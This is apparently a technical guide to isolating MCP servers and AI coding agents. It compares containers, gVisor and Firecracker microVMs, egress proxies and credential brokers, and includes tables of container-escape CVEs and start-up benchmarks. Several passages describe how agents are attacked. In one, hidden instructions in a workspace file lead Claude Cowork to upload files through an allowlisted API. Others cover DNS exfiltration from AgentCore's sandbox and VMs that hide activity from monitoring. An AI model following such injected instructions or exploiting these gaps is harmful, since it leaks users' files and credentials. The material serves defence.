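Secret scanning searches the messages that pass through the gateway for text resembling credentials, so it can catch a tool result that accidentally contains a key. A compromised server with network access can bypass the gateway and send its token directly, so Ana should turn on `--block-network`. She should also turn on `--verify-signatures`, which checks where an image came from but not whether its code is safe.

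The gateway can itself run in a container. Collabnix's command for this gives the container access to Docker's socket, which the gateway needs to start servers. A flaw that let a server run code in the gateway would then give that server control of the Docker daemon. Anyone who runs the gateway this way should update it as promptly as they update the daemon.

Defaults can be stricter than either tool's. OpenClaw's Docker backend, which runs an AI agent's tools, starts each container with no network, a read-only root file system and no capabilities. Any of the agent's tools that need the network fail until someone grants access.

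### How long a container should live

A stdio server's container normally lasts for one session. An operator can also keep one container running, shared by all sessions and users, or start a new one for each tool call.

Docker's start-up time determines how practical it is to start a new container for each call. In Wang and Zheng's tests of Sandlock, Docker took about 0.26 seconds to start a container that ran only `/bin/echo`. A real server then has to load its language runtime and libraries. According to DeployStack, restarting a stopped server without a container takes one or two seconds. The two figures come from different machines, so adding them gives only a rough estimate of the total start-up time.

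| | Kept running for everyone | One per session | One per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in a session of 100 calls | 0 or 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Docker's share of the delay | up to 0.26 s | 0.26 s | 26 s |
| Delay including the server's own start | up to 1.3–2.3 s | 1.3–2.3 s | 2–4 minutes |
| What survives a call | memory, temporary files, logins | the same, until the session ends | attached folders only |
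| Who may see leftover data | later users | later calls in the session | anyone who shares an attached folder |

If a team shares one running repository server that caches search results in memory without recording whose they are, one developer's private code can appear in another's search. An attacker who compromises the shared server during one developer's call can also read everyone's later calls and falsify the results. Running a separate container for each session limits both problems to one conversation.

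Using a new container for each call clears leftovers from memory and temporary files, but it doesn't undo changes to the project. A build script altered in the first call stays altered in the second. Some tools also need state to last between calls. A browser-automation server that opens a page in one call and clicks a button in the next would lose the page. Docker's gateway has a `--long-lived` option for such servers.

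For a server that only Ana uses, one container per session is usually the right balance. A separate container for every call suits a tool that executes submitted code, since each submission may come from a different attacker and the extra seconds of startup are easier to accept. An operator can hide much of this delay by starting containers in advance, provided each one serves a single call and is then deleted.

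### Misconfiguration

The `--privileged` option gives a container every capability, disables the default seccomp and AppArmor profiles, and allows access to all of the host's devices. Docker warns that a privileged container can get a root shell on the host. The option is meant for unusual jobs such as running Docker inside Docker. People also use it to get past a permission error, although adding the one missing capability with `--cap-add` would expose far less of the host.

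**Broad mounts.** Attaching `/home/ana` instead of `/home/ana/shop` lets attempts 1 and 2 succeed again, as it did with bubblewrap. A rootful container running as root can also read attached files that belong to other accounts.

Attaching the Docker daemon's socket to a container cancels the server's other limits, as it does with bubblewrap. Some servers legitimately manage containers, and for those the container isn't a meaningful boundary. The `docker run` option `--use-api-socket` now attaches both the socket and the user's Docker credentials, which makes this mistake easier to miss in a long command.

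**Published ports.** A containerized server that uses Streamable HTTP needs a port on the laptop. The option `-p 8080:8080` opens that port on every network interface, and Docker's firewall rules take precedence over a block in UFW, Ubuntu's firewall tool. Anyone on the same network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, could then call the server's tools. With `-p 127.0.0.1:8080:8080`, only programs on the laptop can connect.

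### Flaws in the runtime and the kernel

A correctly configured container can still fail if the software that enforces it has a flaw. The table draws on Docker's list of its security fixes (2026), BellSoft's *CVE-2026-41568* (2026), and notices from Red Hat and runc's maintainers.

| When | Boundary that failed | What it exposed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | between containers and Docker Desktop's engine | the user's files | Docker Desktop 4.44.3 |
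| November 2025 | runc's protection of kernel settings in `/proc` | the whole host | runc 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 |
| April 2026 | the kernel's shared cache of file contents (Copy Fail) | other containers and the host | kernel update |
| May 2026 | the host's file system during `docker cp` | empty files at any path on the host | Docker Engine 29.5.1 |
| July 2026 | the kernel's IPv6 code | root on the host | kernel update |
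| August 2026 | the destination folder of `docker container cp` | locations outside that folder | Docker Desktop 4.86.0 |

Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that the three related flaws in the November 2025 entry all depended on starting a container with a custom mount configuration, so people who ran only images from trusted sources were not exposed. For MCP users, the danger was a malicious image offered as a useful server. Running the server as a non-root user inside the container blocked two of the flaws, as long as the server couldn't become root through a setuid program. The hardened script meets both conditions with `--user` and `no-new-privileges`. Rootless mode blocked most of the third flaw, which could bypass AppArmor and SELinux. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws.

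Copy Fail was harder to contain because containers share the kernel's cached copy of each file. An attacker in one container could change what every other process read from a file, including one in an image layer that several containers used. Docker's default filter had allowed access to the vulnerable encryption interface.

Docker (2026) describes two attempts to close it. Engine 29.4.2 refused the interface in the `socket` call and also blocked `socketcall`, an older call that reaches the same kernel code but passes its arguments through a pointer, so the filter can't read them. Many 32-bit programs then lost their network connections. Engine 29.4.3 allowed `socketcall` again and relied on AppArmor and SELinux to block the interface on that route, since they check the socket when the kernel creates it. On machines with neither, programs could still reach the interface through `socketcall`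 until the owner updated the kernel. A filter written for one server can prevent this by refusing all 32-bit calls, but Docker's default filter has to work for everyone's programs.

For the July 2026 flaw, UW–Madison lists a fixed version in each of five kernel series, from 6.1.177 to 7.1.3. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on August 27, according to Corgea (2026). Fixed kernels had been available for weeks by then. In June, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) that attackers were still escaping from containers through a cgroup flaw patched in 2022. Installing kernel updates and restarting the machine probably prevents more escapes than adding another option to the launch script.

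### Whether containers are a security boundary

People who say containers are not a security boundary point to the shared kernel. Every container on a machine depends on the same tens of millions of lines of kernel code, and one exploitable flaw in it can defeat the isolation of all of them. The flaws of 2026 support this argument. The maintainers of LXC, an older container system, take the strongest position. Sarai reports that they consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and don't treat escapes from them as security bugs. Rootful Docker runs such containers by default.

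Docker calls its containers "quite secure" by default, especially when their processes run as unprivileged users. It also warns that the default capabilities and mounts may not fully isolate a container, either on their own or combined with a kernel vulnerability.

The hardened launch does better than the defaults against the flaws in the table. `--network none` would have stopped containers from reaching Docker Desktop's engine over an internal network. The account settings and rootless mode mitigated most of the runc flaws. Docker's default filter blocks a process without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` from creating namespaces, which should have prevented exploitation of the IPv6 flaw from inside the container. The two copying flaws needed someone to run a copy command, which an MCP session never does. However, the hardened launch would not have stopped Copy Fail on an older Docker Engine, because none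 of the script's options would have closed the encryption interface there.

This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of hardening because it covers only published flaws. An attacker with an unknown kernel flaw may need only the system calls that every server makes. But attempts 1 to 4 require no kernel flaw, and an attacker who has taken over a popular MCP package is likely to try those first. A hardened container is an effective boundary against them and far better than the unconfined launch that most local servers get.

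How much to rely on a container depends on how much damage a single escape could do. If a server escapes a rootless container on Ana's laptop, she is as exposed as she would have been without any isolation. On a machine that runs code from many customers, one escape can expose all of them, which is a good reason to give each customer's servers a separate kernel.

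## gVisor and virtual machines: not sharing the host kernel

The kernel stores the repository server's account number, capabilities, namespaces, seccomp filter and Landlock rules as data in its own memory. If a flaw lets the server write to that memory, an attacker can set the account number to 0, swap the private file tree for the laptop's and remove the filter. Adding another of these mechanisms doesn't help at that point, because the same kernel enforces them all.

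The developers of gVisor, a sandbox from Google, describe a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". The alternative is to have a different kernel answer the server's system calls. In gVisor, that kernel is an ordinary program that imitates Linux, while in a virtual machine (VM) it is a second copy of Linux running on simulated hardware.

### Opening one file in three designs

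Suppose the agent calls `read_file`, and the server opens `/home/ana/shop/README.md`.

**In an ordinary container**, when the server calls `openat`, the laptop's kernel runs the seccomp filter, looks up the path in the container's file tree, checks permissions and opens the file. An attacker needs one exploitable flaw in any kernel code that the filter allows the server to reach.

**In gVisor**, a program called the Sentry acts as the server's kernel, and a separate process called the Gofer handles the laptop's files.

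1. The server calls `openat`. gVisor intercepts the call before the laptop's kernel acts on it and redirects it to the Sentry. The default method, Systrap, uses seccomp for this.
2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own file tree. It can answer directly for files that exist only inside the sandbox, such as those in `/proc`.
3. `README.md` is on the laptop, so the Sentry sends the request to the Gofer.
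4. The Gofer opens the file with a real system call and, according to gVisor's *Resource Model*, may pass the open descriptor back.
5. The Sentry reads from the descriptor and gives the contents to the server.

A setting called directfs shortens this route by letting the Sentry open files itself, which exposes more of the laptop's kernel to it.

The Sentry handles the server's calls with its own version of each one and never forwards them to the host kernel. It is written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. gVisor's *Security Model* lists the few host calls the Sentry may make, and with the usual network settings they don't include creating a socket. If a server tried to reach the encryption interface behind Copy Fail, the Sentry would handle the call, and the flawed code in the laptop's kernel would never run. To escape, an attacker normally has to take over the Sentry and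 then find a second flaw in the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry can use.

The two-flaw rule has exceptions because the server's instructions still run directly on the processor, and some flaws can be exploited without a system call. gVisor's developers cite a flaw in how kernels handled a rare processor event, which affected the Xen virtualization software as well as ordinary kernels.

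**In a microVM**, the processor runs the guest kernel in a special mode and returns control to the host when the guest needs something outside the VM. KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, manages this mode. An ordinary process called the virtual machine monitor (VMM) simulates the disk, the network card and other devices. Firecracker, which AWS developed for its cloud services, is a VMM that simulates very few devices. It has no graphics, no emulated BIOS and almost no support for older hardware.

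1. The server calls `openat`, and the guest kernel handles it. The laptop's kernel never receives this call.
2. If the file is on the VM's virtual disk, the guest kernel asks the VMM for the data, and the VMM reads it from a disk image on the laptop.
3. If the file is in a shared folder, the guest kernel sends the request to a helper on the laptop. *TrEnv-X* (2025) describes the common arrangement, virtiofs, in which a separate process called `virtiofsd` performs the file operations.

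Firecracker's original design had no shared-folder device, so a launcher would have to copy Ana's project onto a virtual disk and copy the changes back.

A flaw like Copy Fail can still make the attacker root inside the VM, but the damaged file cache belongs to the guest kernel. To reach the host, the attacker then needs a flaw in the VMM, KVM or a helper process. Firecracker's launcher, the jailer, puts the VMM inside its own namespaces, cgroup and filter, so an attacker who takes over the VMM still has to get past those.

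| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers the server's `openat` | the laptop's kernel | the Sentry | the guest kernel |
| What opens a file on the laptop | the laptop's kernel, for the server | the Gofer, or the Sentry with directfs | the VMM, through a disk image |
| Usual route to an escape | a flaw in the laptop's kernel | a flaw in the Sentry, then one in the laptop's kernel | a flaw in the VMM or KVM, often after one in the guest kernel |

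Researchers disagree about whether gVisor is weaker than a VM. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks it below full virtualization because it relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's developers argue that a VM also relies on host code, and that simulated devices can be more complex than a simple system call. The answer depends on the VMM, since a general-purpose one with a display, sound and USB exposes much more code than Firecracker does. For Ana, either gVisor or a VM would be a large improvement on a shared kernel, and the folders she attaches matter more than which one she chooses.

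### Start-up time

*Nanvix* (2026), a paper about a new operating system for short cloud jobs, includes measurements of existing sandboxes. The tests ran a small Rust program that returned a 32-byte web request, on an Ubuntu 24.04 server with two ten-core Intel Xeon processors and 32 GiB of memory. Start-up time was measured from sending the request, with nothing yet running, to receiving the reply.

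| | Plain process | gVisor | Firecracker | Firecracker from a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, median | 3 ms | 161 ms | 1,055 ms | 69 ms |
| Start-up, slowest 1% | over 19 ms | over 1,186 ms | over 1,098 ms | over 84 ms |
| Later round trip, median | 0.12 ms | 0.39 ms | 0.24 ms | not measured separately |

A VMM can skip the boot by restoring a VM from a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a booted VM's memory. All VMs restored from one snapshot start with the same memory contents, including any secret already loaded, so a launcher should take the snapshot before it supplies a token.

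Firecracker's reputation for speed comes from an older figure of under 125 ms to reach application code, reported in *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020). That measurement stopped when the application started, whereas the 2026 one also covers creating the network devices and answering the first request. Neither figure includes the time a Node or Python server needs to load.

As with Docker, these delays matter mainly if every tool call gets a new sandbox. At the median delay, 100 such calls would take about 106 seconds longer with Firecracker, 16 with gVisor and 7 with Firecracker snapshots. Once the sandbox is running, it adds well under a millisecond per message, far less than a language model takes to respond.

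### Memory, system calls and files

**Memory.** Agache and colleagues gave Firecracker's overhead as less than 5 MB per container, excluding the memory assigned to the guest. In the *Nanvix* tests, Firecracker used up to 2,211 MiB while handling 43 requests a second, each in its own VM. That is roughly 50 MiB per VM if about 43 existed at once, but this is only an estimate because the requests came in bursts. Restoring the VMs from snapshots cut the peak to 382 MiB, because copies of the same snapshot can share memory they haven't changed. Snapshots would save less memory with twenty different MCP servers than with the test's many identical copies.

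Real servers use more memory, and a VM may not return memory it has finished using. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *ParaCell* that the VM-based container runtime they tested didn't return freed memory to the host. If a test run briefly needs 2 GB, the laptop may not get that memory back until the VM stops. For speed, VMs often receive memory in 2 MB blocks, while ordinary programs receive 4 KB at a time. In traces of Claude Code solving programming tasks, the larger blocks used 23.3% more memory on average. The host and the guest can also each cache the same file.

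**System calls.** A VM adds almost no time to a system call that the guest kernel can handle alone. On a server with an AMD EPYC 9654 processor, Wu and colleagues timed `getpid`, which returns a process's ID, at 96 nanoseconds in a VM and 404 in an ordinary container. The container was slower because they had turned on protections against processor side channels at its boundary with the host kernel. Linux normally leaves one of these protections off on AMD processors, so containers would be faster on a typical AMD machine than in this test. Programs that constantly jump around in a large amount of memory ran up to 50% slower in the VM than in the other systems, because the processor has to translate each address twice.

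**File access.** Reading from a virtual disk can be slow. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) compares 4 KB operations in an ordinary VM with the same operations on the bare machine, using an AMD system. In the VM, random reads ran at 27% of native speed and sequential reads at 61%, while writes stayed at 95–99%. This could slow the first search of a large repository, but later searches can use the guest's cache. For gVisor, *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports 20–40% overhead on sequential reads in a Kubernetes deployment of healthcare agents, plus 2–5 ms to open a network connection. This overhead made little difference because those agents waited 500–3,000 ms for each model response.

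**Compatibility.** gVisor can't run programs that need kernel features missing from the Sentry, which deliberately omits many specialized ones. Wang and Zheng note problems with build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls. A VM runs real Linux, so most command-line programs work, but a server needs extra setup to use a graphics processor or a program on the laptop.

VMs also need hardware support, which a rented cloud machine may not provide because it is already a VM. Even where the provider allows a VM inside a VM, it can be slow. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which nesting cut the throughput of I/O-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3. gVisor's Systrap method avoids this problem because it doesn't use virtualization hardware.

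### Container commands with a VM underneath

Docker can hand a container to a different runtime in place of runc. Once an administrator has installed and registered gVisor, Ana can add one line to her hardened script before its last line:

```
options+=(--runtime=runsc)                    # gVisor
# options+=(--runtime=io.containerd.kata.v2)  # or Kata Containers
```

The read-only mounts and resource limits still matter. She should test every tool, since the new runtime may not support all the options in the same way. She should also check that the new runtime is in use. With gVisor, she can do this by running `dmesg`, which prints joke messages from the Sentry instead of the kernel's log.

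Kata Containers is an open-source runtime that grew partly out of Intel's Clear Containers and puts a VM around each container. On Kubernetes, containers in the same pod share one VM. A launch works like this:

1. Docker prepares the image and its settings as usual, then calls Kata's runtime.
2. Kata starts a VMM, such as QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor, with a small guest kernel.
3. It shares the image's files and any attached folders with the VM.
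4. A helper program in the guest creates a container there and starts the server.
5. Kata relays standard input and output between the VM and Docker, so the client needs no changes.

On a Mac, ordinary Docker containers already run in a Linux VM, since macOS has no Linux kernel. A process that escapes its container is at first still inside that VM. However, all the containers share the VM, so the process may be able to reach the other containers and any of Ana's folders that Docker has made available there.

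Docker Sandboxes runs a complete coding agent in a microVM. An early preview, described in Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety*, used the command `docker sandbox run` and attached the current folder, but microVMs were still a planned feature. *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) dates the microVM version, which uses the command `sbx`, to March 2026. By September, Docker also offered hosted sandboxes with the same commands, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

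Users can still define the sandbox's contents with container tools. In *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, Bisi (2026) wrote a short descriptor and a Dockerfile, the standard build file for a container image, to add an agent that Docker didn't support. A proxy on the laptop supplies the agent's API key, so the key never enters the VM.

If an agent in such a sandbox launches the repository server over stdio, the server runs in the same VM. The VM protects Ana's SSH key from both. It doesn't protect the agent from the server, or one server from another, because they share a guest kernel and usually an account. Separating them requires a VM for each server or further confinement inside the VM.

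### Choosing among current tools

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a November 2026 comparison for the security company Kudelski Security, covers four tools with different kinds of isolation boundaries: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox as microVMs, and nono as a shared-kernel tool built on Landlock and its macOS counterpart, Seatbelt. NVIDIA's OpenShell applies policies to an agent's files, processes and network requests.

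A separate kernel and a detailed policy solve different problems, so neither replaces the other. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that an agent in a microVM still holds every key it was given. A newer nono feature limits that access by giving each tool call its own permissions. *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (Geiger, 2026) recommends combining OpenShell with Red Hat's sandboxed containers, which use Kata, because neither covers the whole threat.

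Prasakis also ran 23 tests on similar microVM tools for the Mac, including Prasakis's own SideKernel. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel scored highest. A tool passed a test if it had a built-in way to do a task, such as sharing files, so the scores measure convenience, not resistance to attack. Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people, mostly recruited through personal and university contacts. Fewer than 40% of those who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, which suggests that convenience matters.

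### Where Anthropic runs code and MCP servers

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described different boundaries for different products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The container's main purpose is to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep customers apart.

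Claude Cowork, a desktop product for general office work, used a full VM on the user's computer. Anthropic chose this because many Cowork users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. The VM could access the folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder, while credentials stayed in the host's password store. At first the agent also ran in the VM, but any failure at startup made the whole product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent out, so that only the code it executes runs in the VM.

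It also moved local MCP servers out of the VM, for three reasons:

- Servers inside the VM were harder to audit.
- Updates to the VM broke the software that servers depended on.
- Some servers had to interact with other programs on the computer, such as databases, and had to run outside anyway.

Anthropic now treated local servers like any other software a user installs, and let administrators decide which ones to allow. Outside the VM, servers lose the containment it had provided, so a compromised server has the user's ambient permissions unless something else confines it. Running servers on the host also creates a way around the VM. Malicious text in a workspace file could steer the agent into calling a host server, which could then reach files that code inside the VM can't.

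Anthropic's reasons are better arguments against putting every server in one shared VM than against isolating servers. Giving each server its own container image would keep a VM update from breaking its libraries. A server that needs a local database could have access to only that connection. Auditing is harder to solve, because isolation also hides activity from the software companies use to watch for attacks.

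That software, known as endpoint detection and response (EDR), records what programs on a computer do and raises an alarm if they behave suspiciously. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why theirs couldn't look inside Cowork. The VM appears to EDR on the host as a single process, so EDR can't tell a normal git command in the guest from an attacker's program. Anthropic let administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledged that this was not the same as live monitoring.

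gVisor hides processes too, since the host's process list doesn't show them, but it has its own monitoring feature for detecting intrusions. An organization that moves its MCP servers into VMs should arrange for logs from inside each guest and keep copies outside, where a compromised server can't edit them.

### What stays exposed

A separate kernel doesn't protect files in shared folders that the server may write to, such as the project's build scripts. Cowork offers a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting. This limits accidental loss, but a server can still overwrite a script.

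Symlinks can also lead programs outside the VM to the wrong files. If the server creates a link in the project to `/home/ana/.ssh`, the guest kernel looks for that path in the guest and finds nothing. A backup program or editor on the laptop may follow the same link to the real folder. Host programs that process a shared folder therefore need the same path checks as a file server.

File-sharing services, credential proxies and the programs that start VMs are helper processes that run on the host, outside the guest, and some handle data that the guest controls. BoxLite, a microVM tool, lists an attack on its host-side helper as a separate threat from a guest escape. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a symlink flaw in Firecracker's jailer that could let a user reach outside the jailer's folder and overwrite any file on the host. AWS fixed it in versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1. Its own services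 were safe because they already restricted access to that folder.

A launcher can reduce this exposure by offering fewer channels. *Tracekit Box*, a sandbox for AI agents, gives each VM only the channels it needs, using Firecracker's vsock device to connect guest and host directly. A stdio server without network access may need only one channel, for MCP messages.

An attacker inside a VM can target the virtualization software itself. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reports a flaw in Firecracker's simulated PCI devices that could let an attacker with root in the guest crash Firecracker or, under additional conditions, possibly run code on the host. Support for the affected devices was off by default, and versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix the flaw. General-purpose VMs have more device-simulation code to attack, and *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) warns that an off-the-shelf VM can't be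 relied on to contain an AI agent skilled at hacking.

Limits inside the guest are weaker than limits outside it. Only two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM would survive an attacker becoming root in the guest, because the guest kernel enforces the other four. The host should therefore enforce network rules and resource limits for an untrusted server where possible.

Neither gVisor nor a VM fully prevents side-channel attacks, in which a program infers another's secrets from effects on shared hardware, such as changes in timing. Defenses have to come from the host kernel and processor updates. These attacks matter most to a provider that runs different customers' servers on the same processor.

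### The six attempts

The table covers the case where the attacker controls the server's code. The gVisor column is for a server run with the hardened container script. The microVM column is for a launcher that shares only the project folder, with git's hooks and settings read-only, and provides no network device. The last column is for a local server outside Cowork's VM, as of May 2026, with no other confinement.

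| Attempt | gVisor | MicroVM | Server outside Cowork's VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a private key | stopped | stopped | succeeds |
| 2. Write a file that another program runs | partly open in the project folder | partly open in the project folder | succeeds |
| 3. Send the token to an unapproved host | stopped, as are legitimate pushes | stopped, as are legitimate pushes | succeeds |
| 4. Exhaust memory, processor time or process slots | stopped by the cgroup | limited by the VM's size and a cgroup around the VMM | succeeds |
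| 5. Attack the kernel or isolation software | usually needs flaws in the Sentry and the host kernel | needs a flaw in the VMM, KVM or a helper | possible |
| 6. Return a false result | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Only attempt 5 turns out much differently than it did in the hardened container. That improvement justifies an extra second of startup and some memory when Ana runs code from strangers. For a well-known server on her own laptop, she would gain more by removing an unnecessary folder from the configuration.

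## Network access, credentials and tool results

Even inside a microVM, the repository server needs a connection to `git.example.com`, a token, a folder to write in and a way to return results. A compromised server can misuse all of these without escaping the microVM. The hardened launches avoided part of the problem by giving the server no network and no token, but this also stopped Ana's legitimate pushes.

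### Building a controlled way out

Egress control limits where a confined process may send network traffic. A launcher can build it in four steps:

1. It starts the server in an empty network namespace, or in a VM without a network device, so no connection can leave.
2. It adds one channel to a proxy outside the sandbox. The channel can be a Unix socket or, for a VM, a vsock device.
3. The proxy compares the host name in each request with a list. For this server, the list has one entry: `git.example.com`, port 443.
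4. The proxy looks up the address of an approved name and connects to it. The server itself has no way to look up names.

```
inside the sandbox                  | outside
repo-server, git -> local relay ->  | socket -> proxy -> git.example.com:443
```

Most programs find the proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. A compromised server with ordinary network access could ignore these variables and bypass the proxy, but in an empty network namespace its connection fails. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, plain `ssh` also ignores these variables, so Ana's project has to push over HTTPS. Each server also needs its own list of allowed hosts, because a shared list would have to include every server's hosts.

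A proxy has to check the address as well as the name, because whoever controls a domain can point it at an address on Ana's laptop or her company's network. Claude Code's proxy blocks names that resolve only to the local machine or to link-local addresses, which include the one where many cloud machines obtain their credentials. It allows private company addresses so that approved internal servers work. The proxy also has to connect to the address it checked, because a second lookup of the name could return a different address. Attackers exploit this in DNS rebinding.

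A host list also blocks non-malicious traffic that the user never agreed to. In *Three reasons to sandbox every MCP server*, Chi gives the example of a database server that sends table names to its maintainer's domain for usage statistics.

### What each kind of filter can see

| Filter | What it sees of a push | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Address | `203.0.113.7`, port 443 | other sites at the same address |
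| Host name | `git.example.com`, port 443 | other accounts and functions at that host |
| Method and path | `POST /ana/shop.git/git-receive-pack` | branches and file contents, which are in the body |

A firewall can filter by address without a proxy, but addresses change, and a large hosting network may serve thousands of sites from a single address.

A host filter keeps working when a host's IP address changes, but TLS, the encryption used for web traffic, hides the path, the token and the data from the proxy. Anthropic and Docker both warn that approving a broad domain such as `github.com` may let a program send data out through that domain. They also mention domain fronting, in which a program names an approved host when it connects and a different one inside the encrypted request. If the same hosting network serves both hosts, it may deliver the request to the second.

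To filter by method and path, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate for `git.example.com`, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real host. Git accepts this only if it trusts the certificate authority that issued the proxy's certificate. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a sandbox that creates a new authority at startup and adds it to the settings of git, Node and other common programs. OpenShell also requires the host named inside the request to match the connection's destination, which blocks domain fronting. Decrypting the traffic also exposes everything the MCP server sends to the proxy, including passwords. Programs that have to present their own certificate to the host won't work through the proxy.

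A request's method and path don't fully show what it does. Git uses POST for both fetching and pushing, and only the end of the path differs. A rule for the path in the table allows pushes only to the `shop` repository, but it can't distinguish an ordinary push from one that overwrites the main branch. Some services use GraphQL, a query language in which reading and deleting can share one path, so OpenShell has a separate filter that reads the operations in the request body.

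By default, OpenShell logs requests that break these rules but still forwards them. Ana would have to set `enforcement: enforce` to block them. NVIDIA recommends checking the logs to see that the rules fit before switching.

### Approving a host approves everything it offers

Claude Cowork's proxy allowed connections to `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without them. An outside report to Anthropic described how hidden instructions in a workspace file could lead Claude to upload other files through the same API to an attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its allowlist.

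Anthropic concluded that a list of approved hosts grants capabilities, and that every function those hosts offer is open to attack. It added a proxy that reads traffic to its API and passes only requests carrying the VM's own session token.

The same problem affects `git.example.com`. If anyone can open an account there, a compromised server can use an attacker's token to push Ana's code to the attacker's repository. A rule that allows only paths under `/ana/shop.git/` prevents this, and so does a proxy that rejects every token except hers. With either defence, the server can still commit a password it finds in the project to the `shop` repository, where everyone with access can read it.

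### Name lookups in Amazon's AgentCore

A sandbox that blocks all connections can still leak data if programs inside it can look up domain names. A lookup usually passes through other DNS servers to one chosen by the domain's owner. The owner can see the name being looked up, so a program can send data out in the name and receive instructions in the answer.

Amazon's AgentCore, a service for building and running AI agents, includes a Code Interpreter that runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. AWS originally said that the tool's Sandbox network mode had no external access. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026), a report from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, found that code in this mode couldn't connect directly to outside hosts but could look up any public domain name over DNS, which gave it a two-way channel to the internet.

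The code could also read the temporary credentials of its role, the set of AWS permissions assigned to it. Unit 42 says customers often gave the interpreter a more powerful role in Sandbox mode than they would have with open internet access, because they trusted the isolation.

AWS responded by changing its guide to say that Sandbox mode allows name lookups and access to S3, its file storage service. For complete isolation it recommended VPC mode, in which the customer controls the network and can filter lookups.

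The security company BeyondTrust had reported the same gap in September 2025. By its account (BeyondTrust, 2026), AWS deployed a fix on November 1, rolled it back, and decided in December to change only the description. AWS closed the leak on April 15, 2026, eight days after Unit 42's report.

Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that lookups for anything outside S3 now fail. But code in Sandbox mode can still exchange data with other organizations' S3 storage, including an attacker's. Sonrai doesn't consider this a vulnerability, because S3 access is a documented feature and AWS can't know which storage a customer needs. Customers can prevent this by using VPC mode with a policy that allows access only to their own storage. AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services".

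On Ana's laptop, the four-step arrangement prevents lookup leaks because the proxy looks up only approved names. Mounting all of `/run` in the sandbox could reintroduce the leaks, because on many distributions that directory contains a socket that lets programs look up names through systemd, using the laptop's own network.

### Three ways to supply the token

A server that can reach `git.example.com` still needs a token to push. If the token is in the server's environment, limiting the server to approved hosts makes theft harder but doesn't prevent it. The server could commit the token to a public repository on `git.example.com`, or put it in a tool result and get the agent to pass it on.

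Credentials are often stored carelessly. In *Caging the Agents*, an audit of healthcare agents found credentials in shell startup files and in configuration files that any account could read. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), agent software still lacks standard practices for protecting credentials.

A narrower token, such as one that works only for the `shop` repository and expires after an hour, limits the damage. The program that requests new tokens has to run outside the sandbox, because a server that could renew its own token would in effect have a long-lived one. A launcher can't change a running server's environment variables, so for longer sessions it needs another way to deliver new tokens, such as a file that the server rereads. Cowork gives its VM a limited token for each session, and revoking that token leaves the user's own credentials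 valid.

A credential broker keeps the real token outside the sandbox. It can be part of the egress proxy:

1. The launcher gives the server a placeholder instead of the token.
2. Git sends a request containing the placeholder. The proxy ends the encryption and checks the host, method and path.
3. If the rules allow the request, the proxy removes any credentials that came with it, adds the real token and forwards it.
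4. The proxy returns the host's reply to git.

Claude Code's sandbox can replace placeholders in this way, and the user can list which hosts may receive each real value. Local MCP servers don't get this protection because they run outside that sandbox. OpenShell can also limit a credential to particular ports and paths. Narrow limits matter because some web services repeat a request's headers in their reply. If the broker sent the token to such a service, the MCP server could read it in the reply.

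Git normally encodes the user name and password together in one header. A broker that searches only for the plain-text placeholder could miss it, and the push would fail. Having the broker create the header itself is more reliable.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization gateway for agents. It argues that a broker protects better than network restrictions alone, because a tool that bypasses the gateway finds no long-lived credentials to steal. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a local broker that offers narrow actions through an MCP adapter. The broker can perform SSH actions itself, which might suit a code host that doesn't accept pushes over HTTPS. They built a prototype, but their paper gives only a plan for testing it against attacks, so its protection is less certain. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping a separate key for each service in hardware, where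 programs can use it but not copy it.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker sold by their own company, Corvic AI. From inside the sandbox, they made an authenticated request to GitHub and searched for the credential in environment variables, common file locations and the request's own headers. The request succeeded, and they found no credential. The credential also didn't reach three services that echo whatever they receive. All 16 checks passed, but none covered redirects or an approved service under an attacker's control.

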